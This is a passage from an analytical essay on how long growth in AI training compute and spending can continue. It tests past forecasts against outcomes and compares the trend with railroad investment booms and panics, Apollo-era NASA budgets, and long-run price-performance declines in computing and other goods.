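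Using a simpler definition, the ten largest models at any time, Epoch AI found that growth slowed to 4.2× a year sometime between late 2016 and mid-2019, so the slowdown may have begun before OpenAI published its analysis. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the early experiments were small compared with the computing already available, so researchers could enlarge them quickly up to about 10²² FLOP. Beyond that, they needed large dedicated clusters. If so, the fast growth came from catching up with existing capacity and would have ended regardless of the ceiling on spending.

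CSET correctly predicted that the trend would break well before 2026 and that growth would slow rather than stop. In June 2026, when CSET's trend line would have reached US GDP, the most expensive known training run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's chart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the cost of frontier runs at about $500 million and projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. US GDP is about 60,000 times $500 million. Training runs took until about 2026 to reach the cost that CSET's line gave for the end of 2021.

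CSET's prediction did not hold up. It expected "a partial re-orientation away from the dominant strategy of the past decade", toward better algorithms, more efficient hardware and specialized applications, so it advised governments to compete for talented researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on computing. CSET did expect compute to keep growing, but thought that coordinating ever more chips was arguably the main obstacle, and reported that some experts doubted whether training for models like GPT-3 could be spread over many more. GPT-4 appeared 14 months after CSET's report with more than 60 times GPT-3's compute. Algorithms did improve, but developers also kept increasing compute.

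The count correctly showed that compute could not keep growing tenfold a year. CSET inferred that developers would have to rely less on compute, but growth of 4× to 5× a year is still very fast, and a strategy based on more compute could continue at that rate.

Lohn (2023) made a similar inference in a follow-up, *Scaling AI*, showing that compute for record-setting models fitted a line with a kink much better than a straight one and naming diminishing returns as the likely reason. By Lohn's conversion to dollars, a $10 million model would solve 64 percent of the problems in OpenAI's tests of programming ability, a $100 million model 74 percent, and a trillion-dollar model only 91 percent. A cleverly adapted GPT-4 had already reached 94 percent. Lohn allowed that even shrinking improvements might justify the cost, and developers seem to have agreed. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and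 used 25 times as much compute, which is again growth of about fourfold a year. Lohn was right about the kink, but growth didn't keep slowing after it.

### What a count can and cannot show

Counting the doublings left before an assumed ceiling gives an upper bound on how long one growth rate can last. If growth slows first, the remaining doublings take longer and spending reaches the ceiling later than the count implied. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) shows the size of this effect by repeating Carey's analysis with compute doubling every six months instead of every 3.5 months. With prices falling tenfold every 12 years, the time until spending reached the government's limit rose from Carey's five years to about eight. With faster price declines and better specialized hardware, it rose to 12 or 18 years.

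Epoch AI gave the eight-year case a weight of 75 percent and simulated a gradual return to the pace of Moore's law. Its central projection for the largest model of 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range up to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used about six times the central figure. Epoch AI had called its numbers projections rather than predictions, and the gap equals only 16 months of growth at 4× a year. But the projection was too low, the opposite of OpenAI's error in 2018. Knowing that a trend must eventually slow does little to help estimate its level three years ahead.

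A count of doublings also cannot show whether the slowdown will be sudden or gradual. In the earlier example, spending grows 2.7× a year from 0.1 percent of output toward a ceiling of 3 percent. If that rate holds, spending reaches the ceiling in 3.5 years and must then slow abruptly to the economy's growth rate. If the growth rate of spending's share of output instead declined steadily to zero, it would average half as much, and the rise would take seven years. After the first year, spending would still be growing about 2.35× a year. Published estimates of cost growth are too uncertain to distinguish that from 2.7×, so a gradual slowdown could be well under way before anyone could measure it.

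The formula also omits customer revenue, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply cut their investment if it fails to generate revenue.

The same method works for shares of things other than output. In a May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI considered a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their holdings every year while the total tripled. Their share would double 0.42 times a year (log₂ 4 − log₂ 3), so the two doublings to 80 percent would take about five years. The companies couldn't keep growing faster than the total for much longer, because their share can't exceed 100 percent.

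## American railroads: private investment booms and the panics of 1873 and 1893

Growth in American railroad building stopped long before any limit on the number of doublings would have forced it to. Private investors paid for most of the network, in waves that rose for five to fourteen years and then collapsed. Each wave ended because investors began to doubt that the lines would earn enough and stopped lending, not because the country had run out of money.

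### Building ahead of traffic

A railroad has to spend most of its money before it can carry anything. *Long-Term Trends* (Ulmer 1954) explains that any service between two points needs a graded roadbed, track, stations and trains, and that even the smallest workable line may have many times the capacity its first customers need. Builders also looked far ahead, and many finished a line through empty country and then worked hard to attract towns and industries to it, so traffic might take decades to fill the line.

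Companies raised much of the money by selling bonds, which pay fixed interest whatever the line earns. Suppose a company sells $20 million of bonds at 7 percent and builds 500 miles of line at $40,000 a mile. It owes $1.4 million in interest every year. In the first year, the line earns $400,000 after running costs. If those earnings grow 20 percent a year, which is fast, they don't cover the interest until the eighth year. By then the company has had to raise another $4.6 million, nearly a quarter of what the line cost, most obviously by selling more bonds.

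This works as long as people keep buying bonds. If they stop in the third year, the company can't borrow the new money it needs and defaults, even though its track is sound, its traffic is growing as planned, and it may be right about the long run.

The pace of construction also depends on new capital, since a company that can't yet cover its interest can't build out of earnings. Building stays level if investors lend the same amount as last year, but if they lose confidence and withdraw, it collapses. The workers who lay track and the mills that roll rails then lose income, and the railroads lose the freight that construction had created.

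### The boom of 1868–1873

Railroads laid about 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1873. Some accounts give the same figure for 1868 to 1871, but that would require more than 8,200 miles a year, which is more than was added in even the busiest year of the boom. According to Virginia Tech's teaching document *U.S. Railroad Construction, 1860-1880*, the network had about 50,000 miles in 1870 and was growing 12 percent a year, fast enough to double in six years. Expanding it used about a tenth of the country's non-farm labor and half the output of its metal industry.

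Profits did not keep up, and in the fall of 1872 only about 100 of the country's 350 railroad companies still paid a dividend (Fortune, 2026). Europe had long supplied much of the capital, but the Franco-Prussian War, which began in 1870, disrupted European markets for two years. Political scandals had also damaged the industry's reputation. Big European investors such as the Rothschilds would underwrite American railroad bonds only with a US government guarantee, which, according to Fortune, Congress would never have approved.

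Jay Cooke, the head of the country's largest investment bank, was trying to raise money for the Northern Pacific Railroad when the bank failed in September 1873. According to Virginia Tech, the failure was as much a symptom as a cause, since railroad owners and financiers had realized that they had overbuilt and were cutting back. Fifty-five railroads had failed by November and another 60 by the following September, together about a third of the 350 companies. The depression that followed lasted five years, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

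The table shows how much track railroads added around this panic and the next one. It counts all track, including second tracks and sidings.

| Year ending June 30 | Miles of track added | Year ending June 30 | Miles of track added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 6,415 | 1890 | 8,174 |
| 1871 | 8,075 | 1891 | 7,570 |
| 1872 | 7,948 | 1892 | 3,605 |
| 1873 | 5,981 | 1893 | 10,813 |
| 1874 | 3,728 | 1894 | 7,932 |
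| 1875 | 2,297 | 1895 | 3,480 |
| 1876 | 2,653 | 1896 | 5,864 |
| 1877 | 2,992 | 1897 | 2,873 |

Annual additions fell 72 percent between 1871 and 1875, and the four-year average fell from about 7,100 miles before the panic to 2,900 after it. The decline was probably sharper than the table shows, because the midyear figures for the 1870s are averages of two year-end counts, so the 1873 row includes some months after Cooke's failure.

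### The 1880s boom and the panic of 1893

Building recovered at the end of the 1870s and then far exceeded the earlier boom. Railroads added 12,520 miles of track in the year to June 1881 and almost as much the next year. Annual additions fell to about 5,600 miles by 1885, then rose to 11,903 in 1887. Over the decade to June 1890, railroads added 92,000 miles to a network that had 107,000 miles at the start.

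Traffic grew even faster than track, but revenue grew more slowly. Albert Fishlow (1966), in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910*, gives 32.3 billion ton-miles of freight for 1880 and 80 billion for 1890. (A ton-mile is one ton carried one mile.) The average charge fell over the same years from 1.29 cents a ton-mile to 0.92. Freight revenue, which is traffic multiplied by price, therefore rose from about $417 million to $736 million, but revenue per mile of track fell 5 percent. Shippers got most of the benefit of cheaper transport. The railroads' running costs had fallen too, so profits may have held up better than revenue, but the interest they owed on old bonds was fixed in dollars.

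The sequence of 1873 repeated on a larger scale in 1893. More than 150 railroads went bankrupt within a year, among them the Union Pacific, the Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe, and once again the Northern Pacific. By 1894, roughly a quarter of the country's railroad mileage was in receivership, meaning courts had appointed people to run the insolvent companies, and the trains kept running while creditors negotiated.

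This time the building boom had peaked in 1887, well before the panic. Average annual additions fell from about 7,500 miles in the four years to June 1893 to 5,000 in the next four. The individual figures for 1892 and 1893 are doubtful because they imply that construction halved and then tripled, which is unlikely. Late reporting may have moved some track from one year to the next. The average for the two years, about 7,200 miles, is in line with the preceding years.

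### How many doublings each wave contained

Track mileage excludes spending on stations, bridges and locomotives. In *Long Cycles*, Ulmer (1954) measured railroads' gross capital expenditure (new capital plus the replacement of worn-out capital) and found "towering waves". The table shows five-year averages from the same study, in constant 1929 dollars.

| Upswing | Annual investment at the start (millions) | Annual investment at the peak (millions) | Doublings | Fall afterward |
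|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1876–1882 | $254 | $711 | 1.5 | 30% by 1886 |
| 1886–1891 | $498 | $738 | 0.6 | 72% by 1897 |
| 1897–1911 | $207 | $1,123 | 2.4 | 57% by 1920 |
| 1920–1925 | $484 | $882 | 0.9 | 74% by 1934 |

The investment series starts in 1872, after the boom that ended in 1873 had begun. Investment fell 58 percent between 1872, when it was $604 million, and 1876. It doubled fewer than two and a half times in each later upswing. The longest upswing took 14 years, and an AI training budget growing 2.7× a year would double as many times in about 20 months.

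Much of each upswing only made up for the previous collapse. From the peak of 1882 to the peak of 1911, investment grew by about 60 percent, or 1.6 percent a year, while the economy grew considerably faster. Railroad investment had doubled every four years from 1876 to 1882, and that curve alone gave no reason to expect such slow growth over the next three decades.

Averaging over five years lowers the peaks and raises the troughs, so the true number of doublings was probably higher. The annual estimates, not adjusted for inflation, rise from $106 million in 1876 to $450 million in 1881, which is 2.1 doublings, and from $49 million in 1897 to $740 million in 1910, which is 3.9. But Ulmer (1954) warns in *The Nature and Limitations of the Data* that year-to-year changes before 1910 are rough approximations. Company reports to state railroad commissions supplied figures for about every third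 year, and the estimates for the other years rely on the growth of track mileage.

To see how far this could mislead, Ulmer applied the same method to the years 1912 to 1928, for which the government had collected figures on actual spending. The annual estimates were off by 13 percent on average and moved in the wrong direction in seven years out of sixteen. The five-year averages were off by 7 percent, and their peaks and troughs came in the right years.

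The timing of the waves is therefore fairly certain, but their size is less so. Fishlow rejected Ulmer's series as a measure of railroad capital because it omits spending on replacing old equipment. Until 1907, nearly all railroads recorded this spending as an operating cost, so it never appeared in the capital accounts that Ulmer used. In his series, railroad capital grew 167 percent between 1870 and 1910, while mileage grew about 400 percent. Even after adding back the depreciation that the series subtracts, Fishlow found that capital grew only 321 percent.

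The upswing of 1886–1891 is the most doubtful. Company reports imply investment of $251 million in the year to June 1892 and $58 million in the year to June 1896. No reports support the 1893 estimate of $584 million, which comes from the implausible jump in track mileage that year. Without that estimate, the second upswing might hardly stand out.

A recession didn't necessarily end a wave. Ulmer compared railroad investment with the general business cycle after 1909, when the annual data are better. During the two long upswings of that period, railroad investment fell in only two of the economy's five contractions. During the two long declines, it rose in only two of the five expansions. The long waves peaked at or soon after the start of unusually severe depressions, so a drop in building during an ordinary recession was weak evidence that the boom was over.

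### Railroad investment as a share of output

Estimates of spending on railroads range from about 2 to 20 percent of economic output. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) compares railroads with later American infrastructure booms, all of them smaller than its projection for AI. A September version changed some of the averages in the March 2026 draft, as EconoTimes reports in *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*. The last column gives the single-year peaks from *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, a blog post by the venture capitalist Tunguz.

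| Boom | Average, March version | Average, September version | Peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) | 6.0% (1870) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | | |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | | 2.0% (1964) |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) | 1.2% (2000) |

The averages are calculated on different bases, as Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October 2026, so small differences between the booms mean little. The telecom average rose by more than a third between the two versions, even though the years it covers did not change. The railroad average may also be too low, because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock. According to Ulmer, this equipment made up 9 percent of the railroads' fixed capital in 1880, so including it would probably raise the average from 2.24 percent to about 2.5 percent, or somewhat more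 because equipment wears out sooner than track.

Popular accounts usually cite the figure of 6 percent of US output. Tunguz links to an article by an investment firm, Silicon Valley Capital Partners, which relied on a 1960 book containing Ulmer's full estimates. Those put gross railroad investment at $388 million in 1870 and $429 million in 1871, the highest year of the boom. The estimates are in dollars, so the percentage depends on the figure used for US output. Modern estimates of output at the time are roughly $7 billion to $8 billion, which makes the share 5 to 6 percent. The 6 percent figure is a fair reading of the source, though at the top of the range.

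Some details have changed as people repeated the figure. Tunguz puts railroad spending in 1870 at $18 billion in 2025 dollars, but consumer prices have risen about 25-fold since then, so $388 million would be only about $10 billion. *Financed Like Utilities*, a newsletter by vedanjanam, places the peak of "near six" percent in the 1880s. Railroad investment was slightly higher in 1881, at $450 million, but the economy had grown by about half, so railroads' share was nearer 4 percent.

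The peak of 6 percent and the average of 2.24 percent are compatible. Ulmer's annual figures for 1870 to 1890, including the depressed years after 1873, average about $250 million, a little over 2 percent of output, which averaged roughly $11 billion. The agreement is partly luck, since Ulmer's figures include equipment and Van Nieuwerburgh's don't, but it shows that most of the gap comes from comparing the peak year of a boom with two decades of booms and busts.

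The figure of 20 percent seems to have no such source. A commenter called tripletao asked in an online discussion where it came from, and instead found a College of William & Mary working paper that puts railroad investment at 2.49 percent of GDP in the 1830s, 2.51 percent in the 1840s and 2.93 percent in the 1850s. After the Civil War, 20 percent of output would have been at least $1.4 billion a year, more than three times what railroads invested in 1871. The number may have started as the railroads' share of all investment, which is much smaller than output.

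These booms ended at different shares of economic output. Railroad investment peaked at 5 to 6 percent of output in 1871, about 4 percent in 1881 and about 2 percent in 1910, when the economy produced more than $30 billion a year. It fell by more than half over the next decade, although a forecaster in 1910 who treated the 1871 peak as a ceiling would have concluded that it had room to more than double relative to the economy.

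The telecom boom of 1996–2003 went through the same stages, but investment was a smaller share of economic output. Companies expected internet traffic to grow exponentially and laid fiber-optic cable far ahead of demand. Capital investment by publicly traded telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. That is 1.4 doublings in five years, about as many as in the railroad upswing of 1876–1882. Then the sector crashed. Only 2.7 percent of the fiber was in use in 2002, and investors lost about $2 trillion, according to vedanjanam.

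### Cheaper freight on a network that kept growing

Railroad construction itself gained little from better price-performance. An index of construction wages and material prices fell 19 percent between 1870 and 1890, but consumer prices fell more, so these inputs became no cheaper after adjusting for inflation. Builders may have learned to use them more efficiently, which the index doesn't measure. Laying more track mostly meant spending more money, as with the hypothetical roads department.

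Transport over the finished track was different. The table gives Fishlow's estimates of freight traffic and of the average price for carrying a ton one mile, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Ton-miles (billions) | Price per ton-mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1839 | 0.03 | 7.5 cents |
| 1849 | 0.35 | 4.05 cents |
| 1859 | 2.6 | 2.58 cents |
| 1870 | 11.7 | 2.18 cents |
| 1880 | 32.3 | 1.29 cents |
| 1890 | 80.0 | 0.92 cents |
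| 1900 | 144.0 | 0.73 cents |
| 1910 | 255.0 | 0.75 cents |

Freight prices fell 41 percent in the 1870s and 21 percent in the 1890s, the decades when construction collapsed after the two panics. Between 1870 and 1900 freight prices fell by two thirds and consumer prices by about a third, so an inflation-adjusted dollar bought roughly twice as many ton-miles in 1900 as in 1870. After 1900 freight prices rose slightly, but by less than prices in general.

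Freight prices fell tenfold from 1839 to 1900, halving about every 18 years. Investment grew much faster during the boom of 1876–1882, doubling every four years, but the boom lasted only six years, while freight prices fell for six decades.

Prices can fall without costs falling, because competition can force a railroad to carry freight at a loss, and a bankrupt line that no longer pays its bondholders can charge less than a solvent one. But losses can't explain sixty years of falling prices while traffic grew several thousandfold. Fishlow also found rising productivity and examined how much of it came from steel rails, automatic couplers, power brakes and better rolling stock. Railroads could make these improvements on existing lines, so progress didn't depend on another construction boom.

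Fuller use of the track also helped. Ulmer calculated the railroads' capital per dollar of annual output, with both measured in 1929 prices. The ratio fell from 15 around 1880 to 6.5 in 1900 and 2.5 in 1948, mainly because traffic finally arrived on lines built long before. If Ulmer's series understates the growth of capital, as Fishlow argued, the ratio fell less steeply. Comparing traffic with track length avoids this problem. Fishlow's index of freight and passenger traffic rose 16.6-fold between 1870 and 1910, while the length of track rose sixfold, so each mile of track carried about 2.8 times as much. Some of that gain could happen only once, because each line has a limited capacity.

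The early overbuilding thus made some of the later efficiency possible, though the people who financed it often didn't benefit. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar similarly finds that investors lost money in the railroad, electricity and telecom busts, while the infrastructure raised productivity in ways its owners couldn't fully capture.

Neither panic stopped the network from growing. Total track rose from about 82,000 miles in June 1873 to 94,000 in 1877, and from 222,000 miles in June 1893 to 242,000 in 1897. By 1911 it had reached 368,000. The panics ruined hundreds of companies and put a great many people out of work, but total mileage shows only a few years of slower growth.

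The value of the railroads' capital, after allowing for wear, is a stricter measure. By Ulmer's estimate, it fell about 2 percent between 1896 and 1900 because companies invested less than they lost to wear. Even this decline may not have happened, because some spending on replacements is missing from the accounts. Growth then resumed, but more slowly. Ulmer found that capital grew 2.9 percent a year from 1874 to 1884, 1.6 percent from 1894 to 1915, and 0.8 percent from 1915 to 1931, when it peaked at about three times its 1872 value. Cars, trucks and the Depression then reduced it by only 8 percent in 16 years.

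A network of that size takes a lot of money just to maintain. Railroads invested an average of $642 million a year in 1929 dollars in the five years around 1948, compared with $520 million during the wave of 1876–1886. More than 80 percent of the later investment went to replacing assets that were wearing out.

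## Apollo and other public programs ended by budget decisions

The Apollo program landed twelve Americans on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Unlike a railroad that could no longer borrow, it had no paying customers to provide income. It depended on money that Congress approved each year, and Congress began approving less for NASA four years before the first landing.

The table gives NASA's budget from its first fiscal year. Budget authority is the amount Congress allows an agency to commit, and these figures come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Outlays are what the agency pays out, often a year or more later. The outlay figures come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Outlays by Agency*, which starts in 1962, and NASA's share of federal outlays comes from the companion table, *Percentage Distribution of Outlays by Agency*. The last column divides NASA's outlays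 by the GDP figures in The American Presidency Project's *Federal Budget Receipts and Outlays*. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1965 ended in June 1965.

| Fiscal year | Budget authority (millions) | Budget authority in 2025 dollars (billions) | Outlays (millions) | Share of federal outlays | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $331 | $4 | | | |
| 1960 | $524 | $6 | | | |
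| 1961 | $964 | $10 | | | |
| 1962 | $1,825 | $19 | $1,257 | 1.2% | 0.21% |
| 1963 | $3,673 | $39 | $2,552 | 2.3% | 0.41% |
| 1964 | $5,100 | $53 | $4,171 | 3.5% | 0.63% |
| 1965 | $5,250 | $54 | $5,092 | 4.3% | 0.72% |
| 1966 | $5,175 | $51 | $5,933 | 4.4% | 0.76% |
| 1967 | $4,966 | $48 | $5,425 | 3.4% | 0.65% |
| 1968 | $4,587 | $42 | $4,722 | 2.7% | 0.53% |
| 1969 | $3,991 | $35 | $4,251 | 2.3% | 0.43% |
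| 1970 | $3,746 | $31 | $3,752 | 1.9% | 0.36% |
| 1971 | $3,311 | $26 | $3,382 | 1.6% | 0.30% |
| 1972 | $3,307 | $25 | $3,423 | 1.5% | 0.28% |
| 1973 | $3,406 | $25 | $3,312 | 1.3% | 0.24% |
| 1974 | $3,037 | $20 | $3,255 | 1.2% | 0.22% |
| 1975 | $3,229 | $19 | $3,269 | 1.0% | 0.20% |
| 1976 | $3,550 | $20 | $3,671 | 1.0% | 0.21% |

NASA's budget authority doubled four times in the six years to its peak in fiscal 1965, or 3.9 times after inflation. An AI training budget growing 2.7× a year would double four times in under three years. NASA's outlays peaked in fiscal 1966, at 4.4 percent of federal spending and 0.76 percent of GDP. By 1975, its budget authority had fallen 64 percent from the peak after inflation, and its spending was a slightly smaller share of GDP than in 1962.

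From 1960 to 1963 the budget nearly doubled every year. It rose 39 percent in 1964 and 3 percent in 1965, and began to fall in 1966. The figures through 1963 showed no sign of this slowdown, and extending their trend would have put the 1966 budget at about $26 billion, five times what Congress voted.

The constant-dollar column uses consumer prices, and other price indexes give different levels. The Space Report's *Space Data Insights* puts the 1965 peak at almost $32 billion in 2018 dollars, while adjusting by consumer prices gives $42 billion. The choice of index hardly affects the number of doublings, because consumer prices rose only about 8 percent between 1959 and 1965.

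Most of the money went to outside contractors. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, the number of contractor employees working on the program rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. NASA's budget also rose tenfold in those five years, so the agency seems to have expanded mainly by paying more people, at about the same cost per person.

### Who decided what

NASA's fiscal 1962 budget shows how quickly a political decision could raise spending. *Funding*, an appendix to a NASA chronology of the Apollo spacecraft, gives the original request as $1,110 million. In March 1961, NASA sought $1,418 million, but the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed requests for the president, approved only $1,235 million. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on April 12, and on May 25 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end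 of the decade. Congress appropriated $1,672 million, about 50% more than the original request, and added more later in the year.

Kennedy's deadline required NASA to develop rockets, spacecraft and launch sites all at once, and it would need less money when they were finished. In his foreword to the *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976), George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, explained in this way why costs were lower in 1967 and 1968, as development and procurement gave way to operations.

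Apollo's shrinking need for money can't be the whole explanation, because funding also fell for other projects that could have used that money. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, shows Apollo's funding falling by $942 million between fiscal 1966 and 1969, while funding for everything else in the same account fell by $376 million, or 24 percent. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, found serious errors in these figures, but the gaps in the data for individual programs mostly affect the years before 1964.

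Congress was willing to finish Apollo but much less willing to pay for what NASA wanted to do next. For fiscal 1968, President Johnson requested $5.1 billion for NASA. Congress cut the request for Apollo by 2 percent and the request for Apollo Applications, a plan to use the same hardware after the first landings, by 31 percent. It refused any money for Voyager, a proposed Mars lander unrelated to the later Voyager probes.

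They had other expensive commitments. Between fiscal 1965 and 1968, annual military outlays rose by $31.6 billion, mostly because of the Vietnam War. That increase was six times NASA's outlays in 1965. Outlays on the programs now under the Department of Health and Human Services rose by $8.4 billion, partly because Medicare, the health insurance program for older people, began in 1966. The federal deficit grew from $1.4 billion to $25.2 billion, and Johnson, who was seeking a tax increase, came under pressure to cut other programs. But total federal outlays still rose by half in those three years, so the government chose to spend less on space while spending more overall.

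Congress cut NASA's request for 1968 by 10 percent in all. According to The Planetary Society's *NASA's historical PBR request vs. Congressional appropriation*, Congress has never cut a president's request for the agency by more than 11 percent, and on average it provides about 2 percent less than the president asks for. NASA's budget authority fell 42 percent between 1965 and 1974, before adjusting for inflation, so presidents must also have asked for less, either because they wanted to spend less or because they expected Congress to refuse more.

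NASA decided to stop building the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, before anyone had landed there. Funding for the rocket peaked at $1.18 billion in fiscal 1966 and fell to $534 million in 1969, although some of the 1969 drop may reflect a change in accounting, because the budget line for operations rose by $250 million. In August 1968, eleven months before the first landing, NASA's administrator, James Webb, declined to order parts for a sixteenth rocket. His successor, Thomas Paine, announced in January 1970 that production would stop after the fifteenth, and NASA cancelled three planned landings that year. Thirteen Saturn Vs flew, the last in 1973 to launch the Skylab space station.

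President Nixon received proposals for a larger space station, a lunar base and an expedition to Mars. In March 1970, he said that space spending would have to compete with other national priorities, and in 1972 he approved only the Space Shuttle. NASA had met its original goal and had no sales to support the program, so it needed a new political reason for a large budget, and Nixon did not provide one.

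### The peak shares used in writing on AI

Writers on AI often use Apollo and the Manhattan Project to estimate how much a government might spend on AI. Their estimates of Apollo's peak share of GDP range from about 0.5 percent (Carey) to 2.2 percent (Lohn and Musser), with Epoch AI at 0.8 percent.

The highest figure, CSET's 2.2 percent of GDP, is a mistake. CSET cites a Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), which puts Apollo's peak at 2.2 percent of federal outlays and 0.4 percent of GDP. In fiscal 1966, Apollo received $2.97 billion, which was 2.2 percent of federal outlays ($134.5 billion) and 0.38 percent of GDP ($780.5 billion). CSET converted its figure to about $450 billion a year at the size of today's economy, but the correct share would be about $80 billion. The error makes little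 difference to CSET's forecast, in which training cost passes $450 billion in October 2024 and would have passed $80 billion only eight or nine months earlier.

Carey's figure is too low for a different reason. Carey divided $4.5 billion, from a table on NASA's history website, by a GDP of $815 billion. Dreier explains that the table covers only NASA's research and development account, not construction or administration. NASA's actual outlays that year were $5.9 billion. Dividing them by GDP for the fiscal year, rather than the calendar year Carey used, gives 0.76 percent, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.8.

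Epoch AI's 0.8 percent is therefore right for NASA as a whole, and Stine's 0.4 percent is close for Apollo alone, though it may be slightly low. Dreier puts Apollo's total cost at $25.8 billion, including facilities and salaries, while Stine uses $19.4 billion. If Stine's figure for 1966 is too low by the same proportion, Apollo's peak share was about 0.5 percent. The true share is probably a little lower, because NASA had done much of its construction before 1966.

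Epoch AI puts the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4 percent of GDP, and Carey puts it at about 1 percent. Stine's report supports the lower figure, giving a peak of 0.4 percent of GDP and 1.0 percent of federal outlays. It dates the peak to 1946, but the two shares are consistent only with 1945, when GDP was $226.4 billion and outlays were $92.7 billion. In 1946, outlays fell to $55.2 billion, and 0.4 percent of GDP would have been 1.7 percent of outlays.

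Carey relied on a 2017 study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, which put the Manhattan Project's three-year cost of $2 billion at nearly 1 percent of 1945 GDP. The figure is correct, but it divides three years of spending by one year of output, and Carey took it for a peak annual share. The same method would put Apollo's cost at 3.3 percent of GDP. Lowering Carey's spending limit for the US government from 1 percent of GDP to 0.4 percent would move the date it is reached five or six months earlier.

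### Accelerators and the Superconducting Super Collider

The long rise in the record energy of particle accelerators depended on new techniques as well as larger budgets. In the early 1950s, physicists learned to keep a beam narrow by alternating the direction in which successive magnets focus it, which allowed much smaller magnets. Brookhaven National Laboratory's Cosmotron reached 3.3 billion electronvolts in 1953. Its successor, which used the new technique, reached ten times that energy in 1960.

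The Superconducting Super Collider, which the US government began building in Texas, depended more on size. In a ring-shaped accelerator, the attainable energy is proportional to magnet strength times ring size. Physicists designed the Super Collider to collide protons at 40 trillion electronvolts, 22 times the energy of the Tevatron near Chicago, then the record holder. The new ring would have been 87 kilometers around, 14 times as long as the Tevatron's, with magnets about 1.6 times as strong as the Tevatron's in operation. On a logarithmic scale, the longer ring supplied about 85 percent of the increase in energy. Lengthening a ring mostly means paying for more tunnel and more magnets.

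The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993. Congress cancelled the project that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion. Even at $11 billion over ten years, the machine would have cost less than 0.02 percent of GDP a year. CERN, the European physics laboratory, later set the record for collision energy with the Large Hadron Collider, which it built by putting stronger magnets into an existing 27-kilometer tunnel. Its collisions have reached 13.6 trillion electronvolts, about a third of the energy planned for the Texas collider.

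### A ceiling set by politics

None of these programs came close to the limit of what the economy could have supported. Military outlays were 9 percent of GDP in fiscal 1968, when NASA's had already fallen to 0.53 percent. In 1944, federal spending was 43 percent of GDP, mainly for the war, while spending on the Manhattan Project never exceeded about 0.4 percent. If NASA's peak budget had doubled three more times, it would still have been smaller than the military budget.

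Past peaks are therefore a weak basis for a spending ceiling, because they reflect how much politicians wanted to spend on particular goals, and those wishes changed quickly. Stine also examined federal research on energy technology, which grew after the 1973 oil crisis and peaked in 1980 at only 0.1 percent of GDP. Funding for most of the energy programs then declined steadily through the 1980s, as oil became cheaper and the Reagan administration withdrew support. Stine found a rapid rise followed by a rapid fall in all three cases.

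The political limit on a program's spending can also rise. Allen and Chan estimate that nuclear weapons took 30 percent of US defense spending between 1947 and 1952. The federal budget averaged about 15 percent of GDP over that period, so if defense took even a third of it, nuclear weapons averaged about 1.5 percent of GDP, nearly four times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Carey's figure of 4.5 percent of GDP is too high for the whole period because it applies the 30 percent share to defense spending in 1952, which was 15 percent of GDP. The first bomb had met the Manhattan Project's goal, but the arms race with the Soviet Union gave the government a reason to keep buying more.

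## Why price-performance trends have lasted longer, and what they cost to sustain

Railroad investment never rose for more than 14 years before falling, and NASA's budget rose for six years, but the cost of computing has been falling for about eight decades. The table compares computing with four other goods that kept getting cheaper.

| Good | Period | Fall in price | Halvings | Years per halving |
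|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1940s to 2000–2006 | 190 billion-fold | 37 | 1.5 |
| Sequencing a human genome | 2001–2022 | 180,000-fold | 17 | 1.2 |
| Solar modules, per watt | 1976–2019 | 280-fold | 8 | 5 |
| Lithium-ion cells, per unit of storage | 1991–2018 | 33-fold | 5 | 5 |
| Rail freight, per ton-mile | 1839–1900 | 10-fold | 3.4 | 18 |

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives prices and speeds for 253 machines, from mechanical calculators to PCs. The first row compares the median machine of the 1940s with the median of 2000–2006. The sequencing costs come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the solar prices from Max Roser of Our World in Data, and the battery prices from a 2021 study by Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik. The sequencing costs and freight prices are not adjusted for inflation.

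Nordhaus estimates that the computing a dollar buys grew about 1.45× a year from 1945 to 1980 and 1.9× a year from 1980 to 2006. The earlier rate is close to the 1.49× a year that Epoch AI finds for AI chips since 2023. These rates depend on the measure of performance. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose 86 percent a year on Nordhaus's own index, but 68 percent a year on a benchmark based on ordinary PC software. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that costs have continued to fall rapidly, and that the decline has slowed only since the mid-2010s.

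Rail freight is the only trend in the table that clearly ended. Over six decades it went through only 3.4 halvings, fewer than the 3.9 doublings in NASA's budget between 1959 and 1965. Price-performance trends last more years than spending surges, but they don't always produce a larger total change.

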